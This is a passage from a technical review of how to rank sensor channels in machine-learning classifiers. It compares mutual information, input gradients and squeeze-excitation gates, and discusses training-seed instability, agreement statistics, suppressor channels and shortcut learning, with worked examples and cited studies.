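Averaging also doesn't stop duplicate sensors from splitting the credit. In the example, the two accelerometers would tie at about 5 each, still behind the vibration reference. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the total for a correlated group, which here is 10. *Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance* applies a similar idea to brain recordings by scrambling all variables in a frequency band together. It also adjusts for group size, which makes sense for comparing bands of different widths, but not for estimating the damage if all the sensors in a group share a battery and fail together.

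For input gradients, the signed derivatives of matching sensors should be added before taking the absolute value. If the output is 1,010A − 1,000A′, where A and A′ are the readings of two matching sensors, this gives 10, the change in output when both readings rise by one unit. Adding the absolute values would give 2,010.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three of them separately: the network's starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random units during training. They trained a pool of 100 networks for each choice, varying only that choice, and another pool in which all three varied.

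They used small fully connected networks on three tables of measurements and a convolutional network on two collections of images. One of the tables, ISOLET, has 617 acoustic features from recordings of spoken letters. These are the mean accuracies and standard deviations for ISOLET and one of the image collections, CIFAR-10, with 32 examples per training step:

| What varied | ISOLET | CIFAR-10 |
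|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2 ± 1.6% | 86.7 ± 0.3% |
| Data order | 86.4 ± 1.2% | 86.6 ± 0.3% |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9% | 86.8 ± 0.3% |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5% | 86.7 ± 0.4% |

Networks with similar accuracy still made different predictions. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of the networks with nearly the best accuracy predicted different classes. This count includes images where only one network differed from the rest, so two networks picked at random would disagree much less often.

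Apicella and colleagues compared explanations from pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They measured what fraction of the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features the two networks shared. They did this for plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (covering up part of the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network.

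On the tables of measurements, all four methods showed the same general pattern. Networks shared the fewest top features when their starting weights varied, and varying everything else as well made little difference. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout shared more. The differences were smaller for images, but Apicella and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the data or the type of network caused this, because they never tried both types on the same data.

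Runs that start from the same saved weights can make a ranking look more stable than it is. However, the results are for individual features. Adding up many features per sensor could cancel some of the variation, so the overlap doesn't directly show how often sensors change places in the ranking.

### Recurrent networks and early readings

Using more seeds doesn't reveal errors that every run of an architecture shares. A recurrent network reads a window one time step at a time and carries an internal state h forward. The gradient for an early reading must pass back through all the later states:

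∂F/∂x(t) = ∂F/∂h(T) × ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) × … × ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) × ∂h(t)/∂x(t),

where T is the last time step. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, then after 50 steps only 0.5% of it remains.

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that this also happens in LSTMs, even though LSTM memory cells are meant to preserve earlier information. Once the contributions through the network's other weights have died away, each step multiplies the gradient by roughly the value of the "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its memory the cell keeps.

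One test used artificial windows of 100 features and 100 time steps. The windows contained random noise plus a signal: 1 was added to or subtracted from certain features, depending on the class, for part of the time. When the signal was in the middle of the window, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the windows correctly, yet the overlap between its gradients and the true signal was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the signal was at the end, the overlap was 0.019.

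Low scores are normal on this scale, since even the best network in the study reached only 0.124. That network was an LSTM that Ismail and colleagues had modified to give each step direct access to earlier readings. Its overlap was about the same for early, middle and late signals, between 0.103 and 0.124.

When the signal came early, the ordinary LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, close to guessing, so its gradients correctly did not highlight the signal. The result for signals in the middle is better evidence of a fault in the score, because the network must have used those readings to reach 98.6% accuracy.

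In a sensor ranking, this effect could favour a channel that matters at the end of the window over an equally useful one that matters earlier. It needn't affect channels that are informative throughout. In the sound test of Shi and colleagues, LSTM gradients picked out the speech channel better than the gradients of the other three networks. Plotting each channel's average gradient against time helps to spot the problem. If the gradients of all channels rise steeply towards the end of the window, the network may have learned to rely on late readings, or the score may be missing the early ones. Comparing the result with that of a network that has direct access to all time steps can help to tell which.

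### The training objective

The same architecture can also use sensors differently depending on what it was trained to do. Khaertdinov and Asteriadis (2023), in *Explaining, Analyzing, and Probing Representations of Self-Supervised Learning Models*, compared three ways of training a Transformer-based network on six smartphone channels, three each from the accelerometer and gyroscope. The first was supervised training on activity labels. The other two, SimCLR and VICReg, first trained the network without labels to produce similar internal representations for two altered copies of the same window. A simple classifier on top then learned the activities.

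Khaertdinov and Asteriadis scored the channels with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by a coarser map of important moments. The supervised network relied mostly on the accelerometer, while SimCLR and VICReg, which were trained without labels, made more use of the gyroscope, depending on the activity. The paper acknowledges the debate over whether Guided Backpropagation is sensitive to a network's weights. Insensitivity can't easily explain the difference between the networks, because all three had the same architecture and received the same windows. Different random seeds could explain it, and the paper doesn't repeat the scores across training runs. But the pattern appeared in two datasets and for both SimCLR and VICReg.

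They also replaced one sensor's readings with noise during both training and testing. These are the F1-scores:

| Dataset and training | Both sensors | Without gyroscope | Without accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobiAct, supervised | 83.3 | 79.7 | 65.1 |
| MobiAct, SimCLR | 81.2 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
| MobiAct, VICReg | 81.6 | 73.6 | 65.4 |
| UCI-HAR, supervised | 91.2 | 89.7 | 64.4 |
| UCI-HAR, SimCLR | 91.9 | 88.3 | 61.1 |
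| UCI-HAR, VICReg | 90.2 | 86.7 | 62.2 |

Losing the gyroscope hurt SimCLR and VICReg more than the supervised network, which fits the attribution scores. But losing the accelerometer was much worse in every case, so SimCLR and VICReg's greater use of the gyroscope doesn't make it the more important sensor. Because the noise was also present during training, the table is evidence of how much useful information each sensor provides, not of how much a network trained with every sensor intact relies on it.

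A team should therefore report the architecture and training objective with each ranking. If it is still choosing between two designs, it should rank the sensors separately for each, since pooling the runs could make a consistent difference between the designs look like random variation.

### A procedure for repeated rankings

A classifier that already runs on a device has fixed weights, so its sensor ranking should come from that classifier alone. The steps below are for claims about a type of classifier, such as which sensors the next version will probably use.

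All runs should use the same training, validation and test sessions, the same preprocessing and the same scoring windows. The choice of output, the scaling and any baseline should also stay the same. The starting weights, data order and dropout masks should vary, as in normal training.

Twenty-five training runs is a reasonable number. Suppose two channels reverse their usual order in 20% of all models. The chance of seeing the reversed order in at least three of 25 runs is about 90%, while the chance of seeing it in at least two of ten runs is only 62%. If training takes a lot of compute, one can start with ten runs and add 15 if the order of important channels is still in doubt. Caraker and colleagues describe a similar scheme with 5, 10 and 25 models, but warn that repeated testing makes errors more likely unless the cut-offs are stricter.

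The comparison should exclude runs with clearly lower accuracy on the validation sessions, using a tolerance chosen before anyone looks at the rankings. The tolerance should be at least as large as the random error in the accuracy. With 1,000 independent windows and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a much smaller tolerance would mostly select runs that scored well by chance. The report should state how many runs were excluded.

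A channel's **rank interval** is the range of its 25 ranks after dropping the lowest and the highest, and is reported with the median. It shows how much the rank depends on training. It is not a confidence interval for the sensor's relevance. For SE gates, the interval may be wide even if all the networks use the sensors in the same way, because the next layer can compensate for differences in the gates.

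Two channels count as tied if their less common order appears in at least three of the 25 runs. Overlapping intervals don't establish a tie, because two channels can both move up and down while keeping their order. Channel 1 can tie with channel 2, and channel 2 with channel 3, even though channel 1 ranks above channel 3 in every run. In that case, listing the tied pairs is better than giving all three channels the same rank.

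**Duplicates.** Sensors that measure nearly the same thing should appear both individually and as a group. For the example with two accelerometers and small starting weights, the gradient ranking would look like this:

| Channel | Typical score | Rank interval | Rank with the accelerometers as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer A | 5 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Accelerometer A′ | 5 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Vibration reference | 8 | 1 | 2 |
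| Temperature | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |

**Mutual information.** Mutual information with the label depends on the sample but not on the training seed. As with the permutation tests, it is best to resample whole recording sessions rather than single windows. The usual bootstrap draws sessions with replacement, so some appear more than once. This inflates nearest-neighbour estimates, because each window in a repeated session has an exact copy with the same label at distance zero.

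Using random halves of the sessions avoids the copies. With six sessions for each of two activities, there are 400 ways to choose three of each. At least for scores that behave like averages, scores from random halves also vary around the full-sample score about as much as full-sample scores would vary between new samples. One can score and rank all the channels on each half, then report intervals and ties as above, with the same 10% threshold. In the original three-channel example with a few hundred windows, temperature and the accelerometer would probably both have a rank interval of 1–2 and count as tied.

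Training on different sessions can also change a classifier's sensor ranking. After the runs with fixed sessions, a second set of 25 runs can vary both the seed and the random selection of training sessions. If the intervals become much wider, adding recordings will stabilize the ranking more than adding seeds.

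## Measuring how far the rankings agree, and what agreement shows

In the running example, mutual information ranks temperature first, the accelerometer second and the vibration reference last (T, A, B). Input gradients give the order A, B, T. Kendall's tau measures the agreement of two rankings by looking at every pair of channels. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same channel ahead, and discordant if they put different channels ahead:

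τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Both rankings put A ahead of B, but they disagree on the order of T and A and of T and B, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings.

### Choosing a statistic for a short list

Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between a channel's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

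where n is the number of channels. Temperature moves by two places in the example and the other channels by one each, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one large move counts more than several small ones. For example, moving the first of six sensors to last place gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.14 with the original ranking, and a tau of 0.33. Spearman's correlation is useful when a single badly misplaced sensor matters most. Tau is usually better for a short list because it is easier to interpret. The share of sensor pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

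Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked channels that two rankings have in common. It suits someone who has room for k sensors and doesn't care about their order. In the example, the top two are T and A in one ranking and A and B in the other, so the overlap is 0.5. This is the lowest possible value, since any two pairs chosen from three channels share at least one. Random rankings of n channels have an average overlap of k/n, or 0.67 here.

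These statistics ignore how close the scores were. With 200 windows, we can't reliably tell whether temperature (0.53 bits) or the accelerometer (0.49 bits) has the higher mutual information. Tau rises from −1/3 to +1/3 if a new sample reverses them, and is 0 if they count as tied, because their pair then contributes nothing. The range of tau across resampled rankings is therefore worth reporting.

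### How much agreement to expect by chance

Three channels have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. No result with three channels can pass a 5% significance test. For longer lists, one can count how many of the possible orders reach a given tau. With six channels, 20 of the 720 orders (2.8%) have at most two discordant pairs out of 15, which means a tau of at least 11/15, or 0.73. Allowing a third discordant pair raises the share to 6.8%. These are the thresholds for a one-sided test at 5%:

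| Channels | Possible orders | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.47 |

Training more networks doesn't remove this limit. If 25 runs all give the same gradient ranking, they all have the same tau with the mutual-information ranking. Their agreement is good evidence that the gradient ranking is stable, but they still provide only one comparison of three channels.

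Cosine similarity has a different problem. It divides the sum of the products of two lists of scores by the lengths of the lists as vectors:

cos = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

If all scores are positive, every product adds to the sum, so even unrelated scores can have a high cosine. For independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine is about 0.75 with many channels and slightly higher with few. The similarity above 0.7 that Ye and colleagues found between gates and gradient-based scores is therefore weak evidence of agreement. In the running example, the cosine between mutual information and the gradients is 0.65, although tau is negative. Subtracting each list's average first turns the cosine into the ordinary correlation, which is about −0.3.

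### How instability limits agreement

Two scores can't agree well with each other if neither agrees with itself from one training run to the next. Suppose each channel's score is the sum of a stable part and a random deviation that changes with the seed. The correlation between two runs of the same method is then the share of the variation between channels that comes from the stable part. Call it r₁ for one method and r₂ for the other. If the two methods' deviations are unrelated, the expected correlation between their scores is

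r = R × √(r₁r₂),

where R is the correlation between the stable parts. R can't exceed 1, so with r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.7 the expected correlation is at most √0.42, or 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then be almost as high as possible, while 0.1 would suggest that the methods measure different things.

This limit applies to scores from different runs, and scores from the same network can agree more closely because they may share deviations. For example, if one seed produces a network that combines two matching accelerometers as 9A + A′, any good measure of reliance should score A above A′ in that run. With 25 runs, it is best to calculate three averages: agreement within each method across runs, agreement between methods across different runs, and agreement between methods within the same run. If the methods agree clearly more within the same run than across different runs, both are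 responding to something specific to each network, which could be a real difference in reliance or a shared error.

The limit can be very low. On Kim and colleagues' insole data, rankings from ShuffleNet's ordinary gates had an average tau of 0.14 across runs, and gradient rankings had 0.26. The formula also holds approximately for tau when values are this small, and it gives a limit of 0.19. With 14 channels, a tau of 0.19 would be indistinguishable from chance.

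Averaging over runs raises the limit on the correlation between two rankings. If one run has reliability r, the average of M runs has reliability Mr/(1 + (M − 1)r). Averaging 25 runs therefore raises reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.97 and 0.98, and raises the limit from 0.65 to 0.98. However, the averaged rankings describe a type of classifier rather than the particular one installed on a device.

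### How well methods agree in practice

No published study seems to have applied mutual information, input gradients and SE gates to the same sensor classifier, so the evidence comes from studies that compare two of them or use related methods.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. Two of these, LIME and KernelSHAP, estimate importance by altering the input. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

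One test used a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, Spearman's correlation was negative for some defendants. The overlap of the top five features looked better, but any two sets of five chosen from seven share at least three, and random rankings have an average overlap of 0.71. The share of feature pairs in the same order also looked better, but random rankings average 0.5 on that measure. They average only 0.14 on the share of top-five features with exactly the same rank, so a high value on one measure can be weaker evidence of agreement than a low value on another.

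Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The running example suggests why. Its log-odds are linear, so SmoothGrad gives the same result as the plain gradient, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same result as the gradient times the input. In the earlier window with strong vibration, plain gradients and SmoothGrad rank the accelerometer first, while the other two methods rank the vibration reference first.

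Agreement also varied with feature size. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. These are different pairs of methods, so feature size may not explain the whole gap. Still, two methods that disagree about individual readings in a window may agree about whole sensors.

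When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements, in 86% of the answers they either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* scored eight sensor groups in three ways: by the accuracy lost from setting a group to zero, by integrated gradients and by Shapley values. Here are the first two scores for all groups except the two gyroscopes:

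| Sensor group | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 47.1 | 3.4% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 15.8 | 48.6% |
| Ankle accelerometer | 15.2 | 18.2% |
| Wrist magnetometer | 10.5 | 2.7% |
| Chest accelerometer | 10.1 | 22.2% |
| Chest heart signal | 0.0 | 0.6% |

Five of the 15 pairs are discordant, so tau is 0.33, well below the 0.73 needed for significance with six channels. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed much more closely with each other, and both gave the ankle magnetometer a low score.

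The paper treats the agreement between methods as strong evidence that the highlighted sensors are critical. It recommends wrist and ankle accelerometers as a minimal set and says they account for about 89% of the attribution. But its own figures show that they account for only 67% of the integrated gradients attribution, and that the total reaches 89% only with the chest accelerometer included. The paper does warn that safety-critical systems should keep the magnetometer, the sensor this classifier needed most, but someone relying only on the agreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values would have dropped it.

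The mismatch may be partly due to using too few windows. The overall integrated gradients came from 16 windows across twelve activities, while losing the magnetometer hurt classification most during jogging and running. When the study calculated integrated gradients separately for each activity, the magnetometer stood out for those two.

Agreement was higher in a study of brain recordings. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, ranked 19 scalp electrodes by their importance to networks that distinguished 70 people with depression from 70 without. The tau between the ranking from integrated gradients and the ranking from shuffling each electrode's signal was 0.89. This supports using integrated gradients to measure reliance, because the shuffling ranking is based on how the output changes when the input is altered.

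Integrated gradients agreed even more closely with Grad-CAM (0.93), but that result is less informative because the two methods' scores were calculated in similar ways. Grad-CAM locates important moments and can't score individual electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with the gradient times the input, which is closely related to integrated gradients. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had a tau between 0.36 and 0.44 with the other methods. Two random rankings of 19 channels would exceed a tau of about 0.29 only 5% of the time. But neighbouring electrodes tend to get similar scores, so unrelated methods could exceed it more often.

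### When agreement is a reason for trust

*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct. The evidence is weaker if the methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two methods has a 70% chance of identifying the sensor that a classifier relies on most, and otherwise picks one of five other sensors at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right sensor 49% of the time and on a wrong one only 1.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If the second method always copies the first, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree. If the second method copies the first half the time and is independent otherwise, they are right 79% of the time when they agree.

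Some methods agree because of their mathematics. Sarpong and Commey list several that calculate the same quantity under certain conditions. For example, KernelSHAP estimates exact Shapley values. *XALIGN* compares KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, and TreeSHAP also calculates Shapley values, so two of the three methods are closely related. Agreement can also come partly from training, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which uses consensus between explanations as a training objective. Agreement in a network trained this way is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

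In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used 116 features of the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model, to train small classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive. For a neural-network classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient times the input correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effect of changing each feature. For a linear classifier, the three methods gave identical rankings, but these still correlated at only 0.26 with the measured effects.

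Part of this gap may arise because the methods explained the small classifier, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects on the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The low correlations are therefore not clear evidence that the methods described the small classifier badly. But even perfect agreement was a poor guide to which features mattered to the language model.

Input gradients and SE gates come from the same network, so a problem with that network can affect both. In the earlier example with acceleration in milli-g, the unscaled gradients and the gates that minimise the penalty on squared weights both rank the sensors B, T, A. The rankings agree perfectly, with a tau of 1, but the accelerometer is last only because of its units.

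The gate and gradient rankings can also agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to how the network's output depends on the sensors. In the earlier pair of networks with identical outputs, the gate ranking was A, B, T in one and T, B, A in the other, so its tau with the gradient ranking is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second.

Mutual information doesn't depend on the network, so if it agrees with the gradients, the result is less likely to be an accident of the seed or architecture. But both scores use the same recordings. Suppose a device has no vibration reference and the vibration's variance is 2 instead of 1. The best classifier for the collected data then has log-odds A + 2.2T. Mutual information is 0.53 bits for temperature and about 0.3 for the accelerometer. The gradients, scaled by standard deviation, are 2.2 for temperature and 1.7 for the accelerometer. With both channels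 on a common scale, the penalty on weights would also favour a larger gate for temperature.

All three scores then rank temperature first, which is correct for both the collected data and the classifier. But the classifier's accuracy would fall from 91% in the collected data to 59% in use, while the accelerometer alone would give 76%. Agreement between the scores can be evidence that a classifier relies on an informative channel, but not that the channel will remain informative elsewhere.

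Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, describe the same risk in classifiers that detect disease from the sounds of poultry. The explanations of several accurate models may agree because the models all rely on the hum of the ventilation. To catch this, the researchers mark the most important moments and frequencies for each of four models, shift each model's marks by a random amount of time, and measure how much agreement remains. They trust only agreement that the shifts destroy, because agreement about a brief cough mostly disappears while agreement about a constant hum remains.

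The test works for artefacts that last throughout a recording, which would include the room temperature in the example. But it would also reject a real symptom that is always present, and accept a brief artefact, such as a click whenever someone handles a sick bird. For wearable sensors, it could wrongly reject the steady rhythm of walking.

### Agreement in a microscopy study and a walking robot

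Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025), in *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, used agreement between methods to support a claim about input channels. Their networks received three neighbouring slices of tissue as if they were the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, and outlined structures in the middle slice. The two outer slices should be equally useful, but networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs had much higher gradient scores for one than for the other.

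The table below gives the difference between the two outer slices for four kinds of starting weights and three methods. GradCAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. Values can be compared only within a column.

| Starting weights | Gradient | GradCAM++ | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 30.6 | 183.0 | 22.2 |
| Random | 9.6 | 68.8 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, with the green channel's weights copied to all three | 0.3 | 22.5 | 9.8 |
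| Trained on another microscopy dataset | 0.1 | 70.1 | 10.3 |

The methods agree that ImageNet weights cause the largest imbalance, but not on the order of the other three starting weights, although Molnár and colleagues report that the order is stable across methods. Gradients and occlusion put those three in opposite orders, so tau between these two columns is 0. The known symmetry of the slices is a reason to expect balance, and it doesn't depend on any explanation method. The remedy's effect is less certain, because copying the green channel's weights removed 99% of the imbalance according to the gradients but only 56% according to occlusion.

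The networks segmented almost equally well with ImageNet weights and with the copied weights, with a Dice coefficient of about 0.94. Several methods can therefore agree in giving equally relevant channels unequal scores, even when the network is accurate. Someone who interpreted those scores as relevance would wrongly conclude that one neighbouring slice contained more information than the other.

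The closest example of agreement between a sensor's relevance and a classifier's use of it comes from a study of a four-legged robot. In *Nonvisual Classification of Ground-Condition by Artificial Proprioception*, Yamaguchi, Yatabe and Kasai (2026) built a robot that distinguishes flat from rough ground using eight foot-pressure sensors and three acceleration axes. They measured how much each sensor contributed to the classifier's output and, using a method of the statistician Jacob Cohen, how well its readings alone separated the two kinds of ground. The correlation between the two measures was 0.87.

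With 11 sensors, a 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.56 to 0.97, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. But two pressure sensors on the front feet contributed much more than the accelerometer, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation even if the order of the remaining sensors is nearly random. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to such points. The paper also doesn't explain how the contributions were calculated, so it is unclear whether they measure how much the classifier relies on each sensor.

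Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried using only those two pressure sensors and one acceleration axis. Average accuracy was 86%, compared with 97% for all 11 sensors. The lower-ranked sensors therefore seem to have added useful information together, even though most contributed little individually.

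## Explaining a disagreement: spurious correlations and noise-cancelling sensors

In the running example, mutual information ranks temperature first and the vibration reference last, while input gradients put the vibration reference second and temperature last. Both rankings are correct, because they answer different questions. In other cases a disagreement comes from a faulty score, or from a problem with the classifier or the data. Looking at relevance and reliance together narrows down the cause:

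| Relevance | Reliance | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A genuine signal, or a spurious correlation | Test the classifier on new sessions, people, devices or sites |
| High | Low | Other channels carry the same information, or the network hasn't learned to use the signal | Information added to the other channels: near zero if they overlap, clearly positive if the network misses the signal |
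| Low | High | The channel cancels noise or interacts with another channel, or the reliance score is an artefact of scale or overfitting | Information added to the other channels: clearly positive for noise cancelling and interactions, near zero for artefacts |
| Low | Low | The channel is uninformative, or both the summary and the network miss its information | Score other summaries, and train a classifier on this channel alone |

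"Information added" is the conditional mutual information from the earlier section. The vibration reference adds 0.24 bits to the other two channels, so a good classifier should use it. Temperature adds only 0.02 bits, so a good classifier barely needs it. The disagreement is worth investigating only if it persists when the scores are recalculated on different recording sessions.

### Channels that cancel noise

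The vibration reference is a suppressor, a channel that carries no information about the label on its own but helps remove noise from another channel. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple case with two channels. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who treats the size of a weight as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that both channels contain the brain signal.

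In another of their examples, the uninformative channel has twice the weight of the informative one, partly because it varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation raises the informative channel's weight from 1 to about 1.8 and lowers the uninformative channel's from 2 to about 0.8, which is still substantial.

Haufe and colleagues are concerned about uses such as surgery, where someone might use a classifier's weights to decide which brain tissue to spare. Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that other methods have the same problem. For example, shuffling a channel and measuring the loss of accuracy also gives credit to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on artificial data and found that they performed poorly when suppressors were present.

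For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with an activation pattern. With a single output f, the pattern value of channel j is proportional to

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)),

the covariance between the channel and the classifier's output. For the log-odds 10A − 8B + 2.2T, this gives 13.8 for the accelerometer, 0 for the vibration reference and 10.2 for temperature. Dividing by the channels' standard deviations gives 9.7, 0 and 10.2, the same order as mutual information.

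The pattern therefore describes relevance, even though its calculation uses the classifier. The rule 10A − 8B doesn't use temperature, but temperature still has a pattern value of 8 because both the rule's output and the temperature reading follow the activity.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* goes further and questions whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the running example, substituting the definitions of A and B gives

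10A − 8B = 10Y + 2N − 8E.

The remaining noise, 2N − 8E, is independent of the vibration reference, N + E, so someone who saw only the classifier's outputs could learn nothing about that sensor's readings. Since the classifier has removed the vibration as well as it can, it seems odd to say that the classifier bases its decisions on vibration.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) take a different view in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. If a brain signal is unrelated to the experimental condition by itself, but removing it would make the best possible classifier worse, they say it provides "brain state context". They regard its high score as useful information about how the signals are connected, and blame any wrong conclusions on careless interpretation. Chen and colleagues also argue that most explanations should reflect the model itself,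 which favours crediting any input whose value affects the output.

The two sides consider different changes. If a passing truck raises the vibration by 1, both A and B rise by 1, and the log-odds rise by 2. If a fault raises only the reference sensor's reading by 1, the log-odds fall by 8. A maintenance engineer needs to know about the second case, because a broken reference sensor could ruin the classifier's predictions. A researcher who wants to know whether the two activities involve different amounts of vibration should assign the reference sensor no importance.

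The distinction also matters for sensitive information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model might use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A high score for age would then not be evidence that the model treats older people as more likely to be ill.

A suppressor can look even more misleading when a score has a sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood glucose test taken after breakfast:

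G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

G is the glucose reading, C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their example, 15% of people have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 129. After an average breakfast (C = 60), the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is halfway between the two, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. After a very large breakfast (C = 110), the expected reading without diabetes is 129, so the probability falls below 0.01%.

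Ordinary Shapley values therefore link a large breakfast to a lower probability of diabetes, although breakfast gives no protection. Martin and Haufe change the calculation to treat the other features as if someone had set them artificially. An artificially set glucose value carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. But this requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be inferred from the data alone. In the running example, someone has to know that vibration affects the accelerometer and that the activity doesn't affect the vibration.

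### Interactions and artefacts of scale

Two channels can also be uninformative on their own when the label depends on their combination. Suppose two tilt switches each read +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the label is the product of their readings. Each switch alone carries 0 bits of information about the label, but together they carry 1 bit. Martin and Haufe use a similar product to argue that scoring one feature at a time isn't enough, even though it avoids crediting suppressors.

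Signed gradients help distinguish interactions from suppressors. In the running example, the derivative for the vibration reference is −8 in every window. In an interaction such as the one between the tilt switches, one channel's effect reverses when the other changes sign. Plotting a channel's signed gradient (or, for a two-valued channel, the difference in output) against the other channels' readings can reveal this reversal.

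If a channel has a high gradient but adds no information beyond the other channels, the units are the first thing to check. If the gradient is still high after scaling by the channel's standard deviation, the classifier may have learned a chance pattern in the training sample, like Kohavi and John's decision tree, which tested irrelevant features. In that case, the channel's role should be much less consistent across classifiers trained on different sessions.

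### Informative channels with little influence

Temperature carries the most information on its own, but it rarely changes the decision, because the other two channels together usually outweigh it. Without the vibration reference, the best rule would be 2A + 2.2T, and the same temperature readings would matter much more.

Sensors can overlap in this way without being duplicates, because one may respond to the activity only through something that another measures more directly. For example, exercise raises the heart rate, but heart rate may add little information when an accelerometer already measures the movement. Weichwald and colleagues applied this reasoning to brain recordings from 18 men who were instructed either to rest or to plan to reach for a target. Their analysis suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms of 8–14 cycles per second over movement or visual areas. Activity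 in some other regions also differed between the two conditions, but seemed to change only because of other brain processes.

A network may also fail to use a signal that would improve its predictions. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They created artificial inputs, each a list of 100 numbers containing two hidden features. The "core" feature alone predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was never more predictive than that, but they multiplied it by a larger factor to make it more available.

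They then measured how closely a network's decisions followed each feature and compared this with the best linear rule, since even an ideal classifier would make some use of a shortcut. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. When the shortcut's factor was 64 times as large, networks relied on it too heavily even if it was only 85% predictive. Adding layers made this bias worse, while networks without non-linear units were relatively unbiased. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks also found the bias in networks with ReLU units but not in linear ones.

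Similarly, when an image network classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, it relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

Putting all sensor channels on a common scale removes one source of this bias, but Hermann and colleagues also count repetition as a form of availability. A steady room temperature appears in every reading of a window, while a jolt may last only a few readings. A network might therefore learn the temperature more easily, even if the jolt predicts the activity better.

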